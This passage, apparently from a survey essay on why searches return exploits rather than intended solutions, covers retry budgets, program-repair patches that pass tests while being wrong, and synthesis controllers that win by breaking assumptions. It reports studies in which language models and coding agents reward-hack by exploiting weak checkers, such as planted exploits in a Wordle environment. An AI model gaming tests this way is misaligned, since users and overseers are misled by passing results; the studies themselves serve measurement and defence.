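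Suppose a passing program is an exploit with probability q, an intended solution is worth 1, and an exploit carries a penalty of c. Another attempt is then worth making only while 1 − q exceeds cq, or equivalently while q is below 1/(1 + c). For c = 4 the limit is 20%. In the model just described, q is 16% on the first attempt and 42% on the second, so the searcher should stop after one attempt. With c = 1 the limit is 50% and two attempts are best, and with c = 10 it is 9% and the searcher should not try at all. On a single task with known rates, q never changes, so the best policy is either to continue until something passes or never to start. Stopping after a set number of failed attempts can be best here because the searcher doesn't know which tasks are hard, and each rejection is evidence that the current task is one of them.

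The exploit share climbed sharply with K for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which gave those models much larger optimal budgets when exploits did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. Pooling therefore explains why the share rises, but predicting how fast would require each model's own rates on easy and hard problems.

### What later studies changed

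In a reanalysis of the HumanEval data, Iyengar separated two meanings of "false positive rate" that had been confused. The first is the chance that a passing program is wrong, which Stroebl and colleagues found to be lower for stronger models. The second is the chance that a wrong program passes, which was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o across 17 models. One plausible reason is that weak models often make errors gross enough for any test to catch.

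A stronger model can produce more exploits per attempt even though exploits make up a smaller share of its passing programs. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and that the tests accept every correct program. Of the weak model's wrong attempts, 1.5% are exploits, so it produces an exploit on about 1.4% of all its attempts (90% × 1.5%), and exploits make up 12% of its passing programs. Of the strong model's wrong attempts, 31% are exploits, so it produces an exploit on about 4.7% of all its attempts (15% × 31%), but exploits make up only 5% of its passing programs.

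*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training on self-generated mathematics solutions, uses Bayes' theorem to derive a falling share of wrong solutions among those that pass. It assumes that a wrong solution's chance of passing stays constant, which is a poor assumption because Iyengar's figures show that this chance can grow about twentyfold. The conclusion still holds in the illustration, where the chance would have to exceed 75% for the strong model before the two shares were equal.

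Most of this evidence comes from models no newer than GPT-4o. The best figure for more recent coding agents comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which strengthened the test suites for about half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues. The new tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Each leaderboard entry has one patch per task, so the extra attempts made in resampling experiments don't explain this share. These agents are much stronger than the models Stroebl and colleagues tested, but they work on harder tasks, and their greater ability had evidently not made exploits rare.

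Better tests can reduce the share of exploits among the solutions that pass. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 model-written repairs for programming-contest problems to LeetCode's official judge. All of them had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference repair. The judge rejected four, or 1.85%. Contest organisers write tests specifically to catch plausible wrong programs, which few software projects do.

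A retry loop cannot repair a wrong solution it has already accepted. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) gave two small models 72 tasks and allowed another attempt only when the public tests rejected the first. Of the distinct candidates that passed the public tests, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from the other failed the final tests. The public tests rejected the first answer on only 18 and 23 tasks respectively, so the models got no second attempt at the rest, whether their first answer was right or wrong.

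Sharing a budget between tasks strengthens the pooling effect. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) replayed stored samples from older open models on four workloads where only 1% to 9% of attempts were correct. Tasks left the pool once the checker accepted an answer, and the leftover budget was spent on the remaining tasks in rotation. The budget averaged 16 attempts per task over the whole set. With a simulated checker that accepted 5% of wrong answers, between 62% and 79% of tasks ended with a wrong accepted answer. If a model made exactly 16 attempts at a task it could not solve, this checker would accept at least one wrong answer 56% of the time, since 1 − 0.95^16 = 0.56. The observed shares were higher because every accepted answer frees attempts for the tasks still in the pool. Even when the checker accepted only 1% of wrong answers, about 15% of tasks ended with a wrong answer, and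 for the weakest model those outnumbered the correct ones.

Bae also surveyed 221 papers on dividing a budget between inputs and found at least 13 whose methods give the hardest inputs the most attempts. A perfect checker limits the harm to wasted attempts, but with a loose one, the extra attempts go to the tasks where an accepted answer is most likely to be an exploit.

A few attempts provide most of the benefit. On MBPP+, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that four attempts gave a 7-billion-parameter coding model 83% of the improvement it would get from fifty, and eight gave it 93%. This is consistent with the low optimal number of attempts that Stroebl and colleagues found, even though the result here includes no penalty for exploits.

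### Matching the measure to the decision

The chance of at least one exploit matters most where a single failure does great harm and every accepted solution goes into use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives this chance as one minus the product of all the (1 − p_j), where p_j is the failure probability of query j. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users send billions, so failures too rare to show up in the test will still occur in use. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each test query is to produce a failure, even when it produced none, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries. In one group of tests, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

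Someone who relies on one accepted solution needs the share of exploits instead, measured among accepted solutions rather than all attempts. In the first example, exploits are 0.1% of attempts but 9% of accepted solutions, and the user sees only the accepted solutions. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in training, also divides by accepted solutions, because otherwise a model that failed every visible test would get the best possible hacking score, zero.

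When a task depends on a chain of accepted solutions, the share of exploits among them determines the chance that the chain contains at least one. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses an agent that retries each step of a task until a checker accepts it. If a fraction q of accepted steps are wrong, and q stays the same from step to step, the chance of at least one wrong step in m is 1 − (1 − q)^m. At q = 9%, a ten-step task contains an exploit 61% of the time, so a share that would be tolerable for a single program may be far too high for a long chain.

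Benchmark scores that credit a task when any of N attempts passes are especially sensitive to exploits, because one exploit earns full credit. On task B above, a thousand attempts would produce at least one pass 67% of the time but an intended solution only 10% of the time. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar inflation when human annotators checked the reasoning behind correct final answers. The gap between automatic and human scores persisted as the number of samples grew. Flawed solutions were a larger share of the correct answers on harder datasets, and the any-of-N score was affected most. They did not test models trained to reason at length, so the gap may differ in size for current systems.

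A share measured on a fixed set of tasks can also distort comparisons of models over time. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but it could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks instead of declining. If people give each new model harder work, the share of exploits they see in practice could stay level while the benchmark figure falls.

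The decision whether to run more attempts should rest on the share of exploits among the newly accepted solutions, weighed against the harm an exploit would do, rather than on the pooled share. Raising the budget on tasks A and B from 100 to 10,000 attempts lifts the pooled share from 10% to 46%, but nearly all the newly accepted solutions come from task B, and 91% of those are exploits. One can estimate the share among new solutions by checking a sample of those that passed only on late attempts.

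## A search space in which both kinds were counted

To predict what a longer or wider search will return, we need to know how many exploits and how many intended solutions it can reach. Most experiments record only the solutions the search returned. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied automatic program repair, in which a tool looks for a patch, a code change that makes a program with a known bug pass its test suite. They recorded every patch that passed the tests and sorted the patches into the two kinds. Their tools predate repair by language models, so the figures are historical, but studies with both counts are still unusual.

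Long and Rinard call a patch plausible if the patched program passes every test, and correct if it also fixes the bug without introducing new ones. The plausible patches are the satisfying set, the correct ones are the intended solutions, and the plausible but incorrect ones are exploits.

### Two tools, 69 bugs and 16 spaces

The two tools, SPR and Prophet, first run the program on its tests and rank its statements by how likely each is to be at fault. A statement ranks higher if failing tests execute it and passing tests mostly don't. The tools then try a fixed list of edits on the 200 highest-ranked statements. They can tighten or loosen the condition of an if-statement, put a condition around a statement, insert a conditional jump such as an early return, initialise memory, swap one variable, constant or function for another, or copy a nearby statement and alter the copy.

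Many of these edits need a new condition, and testing every possible condition would take too long. The tools therefore start from a template that leaves the condition blank, and check whether any sequence of true and false values for it would make the tests pass. If so, they fill in the blank and test the resulting patches one by one. In the baseline version, a condition can only check whether some value in the program equals, or does not equal, a constant.

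SPR and Prophet search the same space in different orders. SPR follows hand-written rules that put changes to branch conditions first. Prophet uses a statistical model trained on patches by human developers. The model estimates how likely each patch is to be correct, and Prophet tries the most likely ones first.

The benchmark contains 69 bugs from eight large open-source programs. Long and Rinard varied the search space in three ways. They let the tools edit the top 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements. They included or left out richer conditions, which use "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two values in the program. They also included or left out richer replacements, such as the sum of two variables in place of one. The combinations give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 spaces per bug.

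For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. Long and Rinard ran both tools on the other 24, for up to 12 hours per bug and space, and kept every plausible patch. Leaving out the 45 makes the tools look better than they are, since any plausible patch for those bugs would have been an exploit.

### How many of each kind

Thirteen of the 24 bugs are in the php interpreter, which has 8,471 tests. The other seven programs have between 12 and 773. Long and Rinard report the php results separately, and they differ greatly from the results for the other programs.

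| SPR's search space | Plausible patches found | Correct | Exploits per correct patch | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other programs, baseline | 2,558 | 8 | 319 | 99.7% |
| Other programs, richer conditions | 10,823 | 6 | 1,803 | 99.9% |
| Other programs, 2,000 statements | 751 | 6 | 124 | 99.2% |
| php, baseline | 197 | 15 | 12 | 92% |
| php, richer conditions | 330 | 13 | 24 | 96% |
| php, 2,000 statements | 58 | 6 | 9 | 90% |

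These totals combine all the bugs in a group, and a few bugs dominate them. A single bug in libtiff, an image library, accounts for 2,003 of the 2,558 plausible patches in the first row. Without it, the ratio falls from 319:1 to 78:1. By contrast, SPR found three plausible patches for a bug in gmp, an arithmetic library, and two were correct. In php, three bugs account for 153 of the 197 plausible patches, while for five others every plausible patch was correct.

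Giving each bug equal weight changes the figures considerably. A developer who picked one of SPR's plausible patches at random for each bug would get an exploit about 91% of the time outside php and about 48% of the time in php. The php figure is just over half the pooled share of 92%.

Long and Rinard attribute the difference between php and the other programs to php's larger test suite. This is plausible, but the effect of the test suite is hard to separate from other differences between the programs. The compression program gzip has only 12 tests, yet SPR tested all 48,702 templates in its baseline space and found only 14 plausible patches. The number of tests is a crude measure of how well they cover the code around a particular bug.

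### What happened when the space grew

Richer conditions increased the number of plausible patches outside php from 2,558 to 10,823, while the number of correct patches found fell from 8 to 6. The exploit share was already 99.7% and could hardly rise, but correct patches became almost six times rarer among the plausible ones.

For a second bug in libtiff, SPR found a correct patch in the smaller search space but missed it in the larger one. The template for that patch was number 56,644 in SPR's order. In the baseline run, SPR got through 107,534 templates in 12 hours, but with richer conditions it got through only 13,644. One reason is that exploits take longer to test, which leaves less time to reach the correct patch. A tool can discard a patch as soon as it fails one test, but a patch that passes has to run through the whole suite, and here 111 templates yielded 2,604 patches that passed.

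The jump to 10,823 also depends on counting patches rather than templates. Counted in templates, SPR's plausible finds outside php fell from 2,170 to 603. Each successful template produced many more patches because there were many more ways to fill in the blank, and some of those patches may well behave identically. For the libtiff bug with 2,003 plausible patches, the first correct patch fell from 3rd to 104th among the plausible patches, although only two more successful templates had moved ahead of it.

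Raising the number of statements SPR could edit from 200 to 2,000 lowered the count. The space outside php grew about elevenfold, but SPR found only 751 plausible patches. The larger space contains the smaller one and the tests were the same, so it must hold at least as many exploits. SPR found fewer because testing the extra candidates used up the 12 hours.

This fall comes entirely from the dominant libtiff bug, whose plausible patches dropped from 2,003 to 39. SPR tested more than twice as many templates for that bug as before, but it tries one kind of edit on every statement before moving to the next kind, so it presumably ran out of time before reaching the edits that had passed so often. For the other bugs outside php, the total number of plausible patches rose from 555 to 712.

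Results could get worse even when exploits made up a smaller share of the patches found. In php, the move to 2,000 statements lowered that share slightly, from 92% to 90%, but SPR's first plausible patch was correct for 5 bugs instead of 9. This was mainly because the number of bugs for which SPR found no plausible patch rose from 1 to 6.

### Which patch came first

A developer who uses such a tool will often take the first patch that passes the tests. In the baseline space, six bugs outside php had a correct patch. The first passing patch was correct for two of these bugs with SPR and for five with Prophet, although both tools search the same space with the same tests. The exploit share alone therefore doesn't determine whether the first passing patch is correct.

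One of Prophet's five was the dominant libtiff bug, for which it found 1,703 plausible patches. Only one was correct, and Prophet tried it before any of the 1,702 exploits. If Prophet had tried the plausible patches it found for the six bugs in random order, a correct one would have come first for 0.8 bugs on average. Prophet's model weighted correct patches heavily enough in the search that they came first even when exploits outnumbered them by hundreds to one.

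Search order mattered less in php, where exploits were scarcer. Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 10 of 13 bugs, and a random order of the same patches would have put a correct one first for 6.5 bugs on average. Even a poor search order succeeds fairly often when the share of exploits is low, but success depends almost entirely on the order when that share is high.

Long and Rinard also compared the orders for a more patient developer, who reviews up to ten plausible patches per bug and stops after finding a correct one. In the baseline space, excluding php, this developer would review 45 patches and fix five bugs using Prophet's order, compared with about 76 patches and about two bugs using random order.

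None of the other 15 spaces gave either tool more correct first patches than the baseline did. The largest space, with 2,000 statements and both extensions, contained a correct patch for all 11 bugs outside php, up from six, but Prophet put a correct patch first for only two of them.

Long and Rinard say that an exploit blocks a correct patch when the space contains a correct patch but the exploit passes first. Over all 24 bugs, the number of blocked cases rose from 4 to 11:

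| First plausible patch from Prophet | Baseline space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 6 |
| Exploit, with a correct patch in the space | 4 | 11 |
| Exploit, with no correct patch in the space | 3 | 0 |
| None within 12 hours | 2 | 7 |

The rise from 4 to 11 makes the damage from exploits look larger than it was. For three of the newly blocked bugs, Prophet had returned an exploit in the baseline space too. The larger space added a correct patch that Prophet didn't find, so these bugs now count as blocked rather than as ordinary wrong answers. Prophet repaired nine bugs with its first plausible patch in the baseline space but not in the larger one. For five of them it found an exploit first, and for the other four it found no patch that passed within 12 hours.

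Continuing past the first exploit would have helped with only 4 of the 11 blocked bugs, for which Prophet found a correct patch later in the same run. For the other 7, it found none in the full 12 hours, so even a perfect filter for exploits would have left the developer without a patch.

The bugs outside php also show how poorly the ratio predicted success in the largest space. Prophet found a correct patch for four of them. The two for which it put a correct patch first had by far the most exploits of the four, roughly 1,700 and 1,950 per correct patch. The gzip bug had only 13 exploits and one correct patch, yet an exploit came first. In the baseline space the same bug had the same counts, but the correct patch came first. Four bugs are too few to establish a general pattern, but the gzip case shows that the first patch can change while the ratio among the patches found stays the same.

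### How far the counts can be trusted

Long and Rinard judged correctness by inspection. They report that it was always clear whether a patch was correct, because the correct patches in these spaces are small and match the developers' own. That standard is safest when there is only one sensible fix. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developers' patches. They also describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five opinions on each, and all five agreed on only 118.

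Misjudging even a small share of the patches would change the ratio considerably because so few are correct. If 1% of SPR's 2,550 exploits in the baseline space outside php were really correct, the number of correct patches would rise from 8 to about 33, and the ratio would fall from 319:1 to about 75:1. Exploits would still be far more common, but the precise ratio deserves little weight.

The counts also cover only what the tools reached in 12 hours, which was a small part of the larger search spaces. The specification was always a test suite, so the figures may not carry over to formal specifications. The patches were small edits to existing programs, so the figures are weak evidence about searches that write whole programs. However, earlier repair tools had the same imbalance. Long and Rinard cite a study in which only 5 of 110 plausible patches from the tool GenProg were correct, and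 most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality.

### Counts from language models

Exploits outnumber correct patches by less in recent counts from language models. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) compiled hand-labelled patches for bugs in Java programs. RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned for repair, produced 107 exploits and 63 correct patches among its 170 distinct plausible patches for 50 bugs, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Ten older tools produced 690 exploits and 129 correct patches for 92 bugs, or 5.3 to 1.

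The comparison is imperfect because the bugs differ and RepairLLaMA typically proposed at most 20 patches per bug, whereas the older tools searched for up to eight hours each. RepairLLaMA's ratio describes the patches the model is most likely to propose, and a far longer run might find many rarer exploits.

The type of program also matters a great deal. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 patches per bug from older open models and inspected every plausible one. The strongest model, DeepSeek-Coder, produced plausible patches for 70 bugs in one Java collection and at least one correct patch for 50 of those. For C and C++, it produced plausible patches for 27 bugs and a correct one for only 6. A newer repair tool built on GPT-4o, described in *PracRepair* (2026), found plausible patches for 413 Java bugs and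 correct ones for 333. These counts treat a bug as correctly fixed if any of its plausible patches is correct, so they leave out exploits that passed alongside a correct patch.

Weak checks still let many exploits through. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined 31 GPT-4o patches that stopped an operating-system kernel from crashing. It classified 10 as plausibly correct and 7 as helpful, meaning they changed the right functions but did not properly address the cause. The other 14 did nothing useful beyond preventing the crash.

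Patches written by coding agents have become difficult to sort into intended and unintended solutions. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests for real software issues. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 as wrong, and newly generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the developers' own patches. The auditors examined 77 of those 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

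## What a search reaches first

In Long and Rinard's baseline search space, Prophet's learned ranking put the one correct patch for a libtiff bug ahead of 1,702 exploits. So the number of solutions of each kind can't fully explain which one a search finds first. There are at least four possible explanations.

The first solution a search finds may belong to whichever kind, intended or unintended, is more numerous (abundance) or takes less effort to find (ease). It may be the shortest solution that passes (simplicity). Or some feature of the search procedure, such as a ranking rule, may put it ahead of the rest (search order). These explanations often predict the same solution. A program that "sorts" by returning an empty list is short, easy to find and, with padding, available in countless versions, so a search that returned it would not show which explanation was right. Cases where the explanations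 predict different solutions are more useful for telling them apart.

| Explanation | Searches where it decides | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Uniform random draws from all candidates | A few solutions are far likelier proposals than the rest |
| Ease | Agents that can work towards either kind and stop at the first success | The agent never looks for the cheaper kind |
| Simplicity | Enumeration from the shortest candidate up, or random program text | The procedure does not favour short candidates |
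| Search order | Ranked lists and deterministic solvers | Nobody knows the ranking or the algorithm |

Search order trivially determines the result, because a search returns whatever it reaches first. It explains the result only when someone can identify what produced the order. The other three are ways to predict the order without knowing what produced it.

### The cheaper discovery

Suppose an agent can succeed either by doing the task or by finding a flaw in the check. Exploits turn up at an average rate of u per hour of search and intended solutions at a rate of i, and neither rate changes over time. As with independent attempts that continue until something passes, the probability that an exploit comes first is

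u / (u + i).

If a search takes two hours on average to find an exploit and eight to find an intended solution, the rates are 0.5 and 0.125 per hour, and it finds an exploit first 80% of the time.

The number of solutions affects the result only through these rates. Suppose one exploit takes an hour to find on average, and each of 1,000 intended solutions would take 10,000 hours on its own. The search finds intended solutions at a combined rate of 0.1 per hour, so the exploit comes first with probability 1/1.1, or 91%, although it is only one of 1,001 solutions. This may be why AI systems first solved some Erdős problems under an easier reading than the intended one.

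Simple solutions are also not always easy to find. If a checker accepts anything that comes with a secret 12-character password, the exploit is very short, but a search that has to guess the password could run for years. The same search might find the intended program in an afternoon, even if that program is a thousand times longer.

The formula assumes that the search looks for both kinds all the time. An agent may instead divide its effort. If it spends a fraction f of its time looking for exploits and the rest on the task, the probability becomes

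uf / (uf + i(1 − f)).

With u = 1 and i = 0.1, an agent that spends 1% of its time looking for exploits finds one before an intended solution about 9% of the time. An agent that never looks for exploits and never stumbles on one will not find one, however easy it is to find.

One experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied how hard an exploit was to find while keeping the task the same. The task was Wordle, a game in which the player deduces a five-letter word from feedback on earlier guesses. The experimenters planted one exploit and made it harder to find across six levels, from trivial to well hidden. They ran each of five models 30 times per level. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the proportion of runs in which the model used an exploit fell with each increase in difficulty. The number of planted exploits does not explain this decline, because it was the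 same at every level.

The other two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, used the exploit in every run at the easiest level and in no run at the five harder ones. Constant rates would produce a gradual decline, so this looks more like a change in f. The models did not have to search for the exploit at the easiest level and may never have started searching for it at the harder ones. With 30 runs per condition, the standard error of each proportion can be as high as 9 percentage points, so the general decline is better established than its exact shape. The experiment recorded whether a run contained an exploit at all, which is not quite the same as recording what the search hit first.

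Making the task harder should have the opposite effect, because it lowers i. The same researchers tested this with three games at five levels of difficulty each, and for most models and games the exploit rate rose with every level. This is weaker evidence for ease in particular, because the intended solution can become longer as well as harder to find. The researchers made the Tower of Hanoi harder by going from three disks to seven, which lengthens the shortest legal solution from 7 moves to 127, so simplicity also predicts a higher exploit rate.

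All five models exploited less often when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly forbade exploits, though the rate did not reach zero. These instructions did not make either route easier or harder. Models also differed in which exploits they used. In the benchmark's main results, GPT-5.4 never used one type of exploit but used another in 28% of runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast used the same two types in 56% and 32% of runs. The rate u therefore depends on both the searcher and the exploit, and a value measured for one model may not hold for another.

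### Short solutions

The most direct way to search by simplicity is to test every candidate from shortest to longest and stop at the first that passes. If candidates are strings of bits, there are about two million of up to 20 bits and about a billion shorter than 30 bits. The search will therefore reach a 20-bit exploit within about the first two million attempts, and a 30-bit intended solution no earlier than about the billionth. Allowing more attempts doesn't change which solution is found first, because the search has already stopped at the exploit.

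A softer version draws program text at random, like Hubinger's tape of coin tosses, and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. If there are N_u exploits of length L_u and N_i intended solutions of length L_i, the odds that an exploit comes first are

(N_u / N_i) × 2^(L_i − L_u).

Each extra bit of length halves a solution's weight, so a kind of solution that is ten bits longer needs 1,024 times as many solutions to have the same total weight. One 20-bit exploit weighs about as much as 1,000 intended solutions of 30 bits each. From this same set of solutions, a uniform draw returns the exploit about 0.1% of the time, generating random text produces it first about 51% of the time, and enumeration by length always finds it first.

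Program repair is the best-known case of simple exploits filling a search's output. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches that three early repair tools had reported. Many were reported despite failing the tests they were supposed to pass, because some test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code. Of the patches that produced the right outputs, the great majority amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function.

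| Tool | Patches that passed | Equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 |
| AE | 27 | 22 |

Together, these make up 163 of 181, or 90%. Most of these patches removed functionality that the tests barely covered, and some introduced new security holes. GenProg found a correct patch for only 2 of 105 defects.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can do little except delete code. It removes a line or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a return statement. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, 10 for RSRepair and 27 for AE. It found correct patches for three, at least as many as any of the others. The older tools gained almost nothing from their more elaborate edits. Kali's three correct patches show that a simple solution is not always an exploit, since removing code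 is sometimes the right repair.

The 90% reflects the abundance of patches equivalent to deletions and the near-randomness of the search, as well as the simplicity of deletions. GenProg's patches often looked complicated, and only analysis showed that they did the same thing as a deletion. A simple change in behaviour can be written in many ways, so a search that draws patches more or less at random will come across it often. In that sense, the deletions were abundant because they were simple. GenProg's search was also close to random in practice. It scored candidates by the number of tests they passed, and since most defects came with a single failing test, the score hardly distinguished one failed attempt from another.

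The search space also contributed. When Qi and colleagues gave GenProg better tests that ruled out its incorrect patches, it found no patches at all for those defects. Long and Rinard found that the search space of SPR, a later tool, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were in GenProg's space. For most defects, GenProg had no intended solution to find. Developers had written longer patches for the same defects because shorter ones would not have fixed them.

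Simplicity favours the intended solution when the exploit requires a longer program. For example, a program can pass a test suite by storing the expected answers. Suppose each stored answer takes 40 bits, the code that looks it up takes 100, and a real sorting routine takes 900. The two programs are the same length at 20 tests. With 10 tests, the lookup program is 500 bits long and outweighs the sorting routine by a factor of 2^400. With 30 tests, it is 1,300 bits long and the sorting routine outweighs it by the same factor. A test suite can therefore defeat this exploit without testing every input, because it only has to make the exploit longer than the real program.

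A program that sorts correctly only when it detects a test is longer still, because it needs the whole sorting routine, a way of detecting tests and the code for its other behaviour. Carlsmith considers a similar disadvantage for schemers, which have to reason about the pretence as well as the task. But the extra length reduces the weight of each pretending program separately, and there may be many such programs. If the additions take 20 bits, there are about a million ways to fill them in. If a tenth of those ways work, the pretending programs together weigh about a tenth as much as the plain sorting routine, even though each one weighs only about a millionth as much. In this example, a search that favours simpler programs would usually, but not always, return the plain routine first.

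### Controllers that win by default

Some solvers are deterministic, so their entire search weight falls on one solution. Reactive synthesis is a good place to study them. A reactive controller, such as the software that directs a robot, reads what its surroundings are doing, chooses an action, and repeats this indefinitely. A synthesis tool builds the controller automatically from a formula. The formula usually has two parts: assumptions about how the environment behaves and guarantees that the controller must deliver. It has the form

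assumptions → guarantees.

The assumptions are necessary because no controller can guarantee that a robot will patrol two rooms if the door between them may stay shut forever. But the formula is an implication, which is also true when its first part is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making the assumptions fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

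Their formal example is a system that must grant each request on the next step. The environment is assumed to make infinitely many requests but never repeat one before receiving a grant. A controller that grants nothing meets this specification. After the first request, the environment has to wait for a grant that never comes, so it can't make infinitely many requests. This violates the assumptions, so the controller no longer has to grant anything.

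Practical tools avoid this particular result. Many of them use GR(1), the class of formulas mentioned earlier, for which synthesis takes singly exponential time rather than the doubly exponential time needed for full temporal logic. Under the usual GR(1) rules, a controller may not break a guarantee about individual steps before the environment has broken an assumption about individual steps, so granting nothing would break "grant on the next step" too early. But if the guarantee requires only that each request eventually receive a grant, the controller doesn't break it at any particular step, and granting nothing works again.

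Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that slugs, a widely used GR(1) tool, regularly produces controllers that prevent the specification's assumptions from holding. In their example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells. The robot must visit two opposite corners infinitely often, and the assumption is that the obstacle visits the other two infinitely often. The intended strategy, in which the robot waits for the obstacle to pass and then takes its own turn, has ten states, while the strategy slugs produces has five. In the slugs strategy, the robot either stays forever in one of the obstacle's corners or parks in the passage between the two halves of the maze, depending on how the obstacle moves.

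Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, trace the exploit to the order in which the slugs algorithm finds moves. The exploit is also simpler than the intended strategy, but slugs does not search for the smallest controller. The solver works backwards from the robot's goal. It collects the positions from which the robot can force its way to the goal, then the positions from which it can force its way to those, and so on. Along the way, it also adds positions where the robot may wait for as long as some assumption remains unfulfilled. At each position, the finished strategy takes the move that the computation found first.

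Early in its search, the solver can find moves that break the assumptions. If a move leaves the environment with no legal reply, the robot wins immediately, so the solver collects that position in its first round, before many positions that lead to the goal. The solver also doesn't distinguish between a robot waiting for a door that can still open and a robot standing where it keeps the door shut.

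Ehlers and colleagues specified a robot that patrols between two cells on a 15-by-8 grid while an obstacle moves around. The specification assumed that the obstacle would eventually move out of the way. With the obstacle standing in a corner, the robot headed for its goal if it was already very close, and otherwise went to trap the obstacle. The specification and the solver were the same in both cases, so the share of exploits among all possible controllers can't explain the difference. The robot's position can explain it, because the order in which the solver had found the available moves depended on that position.

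Even the order in which a specification file declares its variables can decide which solution a solver returns. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, synthesized a coffee-machine controller 40 times from one specification, changing only that order. In 22 runs slugs returned a cycle of four states, and in the other 18 it returned a five-state version that repeats one action unnecessarily. The longer version appeared exactly when one particular variable came first. Both controllers make coffee, so neither is an exploit. But the same set of controllers satisfied the specification in every run, and a solver that favoured simplicity would have returned the shorter one all 40 times.

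Conner and colleagues also found an exploit created by their own attempt to close a gap. Their controllers rely on the assumption that an action will succeed if the robot keeps retrying it, because otherwise it could fail forever. A simple version of this assumption was too weak for two of their tasks, so they added a flag that stays on from the first attempt at an action until the action succeeds. The assumption then required that, infinitely often, either the flag is off or the action succeeds. But the controller determines whether the robot retries. If the robot stops trying after a failure, the flag stays on and the action never succeeds, so the environment can't meet the assumption and the controller no longer has to finish the task. In a simulated delivery task, the solver returned a controller that could enter a three-state loop in which the robot repeatedly tries to place an item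 and never drives anywhere.

The same loophole existed in their specifications for an extended coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle, but the controllers that the solver slugs returned for those tasks passed a check for loops of this kind. A solver can therefore return acceptable solutions on some tasks and an exploit on another, even when all the specifications admit exploits.

### Removing the temptation or changing the order

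The solver's order produces these controllers, but Ehlers and colleagues decided against changing it. Taking the earliest move guarantees that the robot makes progress towards its goal, and a different rule would need a new proof that the controller works. They also rejected adding exceptions to the specification for each way of breaking the assumptions, since such cases can be numerous and hard to find.

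Ehlers and colleagues changed what counts as a solution so that their solver accepts only cooperative controllers, which always leave the environment some way to meet its assumptions. On the small grid, this raised the total time from 0.8 to 1.3 seconds. On a maze of 32 by 32 cells, it raised the time from about 28 seconds to 464 and nearly tripled memory use. Some specifications have no cooperative controller. For these, they suggest using an ordinary controller until the robot reaches a position from which cooperation is possible.

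Majumdar and colleagues similarly require that, after any finite stretch of behaviour, the environment can still meet its assumptions. For the six-cell maze, their solver returned the intended ten-state strategy. They also show that no extra formula of the usual kind can express this requirement, because such a formula is true or false of a single run, while the requirement concerns what else could have happened at each point in the run. Even a more careful author therefore could not have ruled out these exploits by adding another guarantee in the same language. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, synthesize controllers that do not block any assumption even where the specification would allow it.

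Another approach is to look for the loophole before synthesis. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2018) calls a specification non-well-separated if a controller can satisfy it by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions. The test replaces the guarantees with one that is impossible to meet and checks whether the controller can still win. If it can, it must be winning by forcing the environment to break the assumptions. The test detects that an exploit exists, but not whether the solver will return it. The coffee machine and river puzzle would both have failed the test, even though both had usable controllers.

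Conner and colleagues therefore also audit the finished controller. Their auditor checks every reachable state for loops from which the goal can't be reached, which takes time proportional to the size of the controller. The largest version had 677 states. A controller can pass this audit and still stay in a loop forever if the loop has an exit it never takes. They recommend rewriting the specification as well, so that a failed attempt temporarily counts as meeting the controller's obligation. Without the flag, this was the only formulation that produced working controllers in all six of their comparisons. However, it guarantees less, because a controller whose actions fail forever would satisfy it without reaching the goal.

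### Volume and simplicity in neural networks

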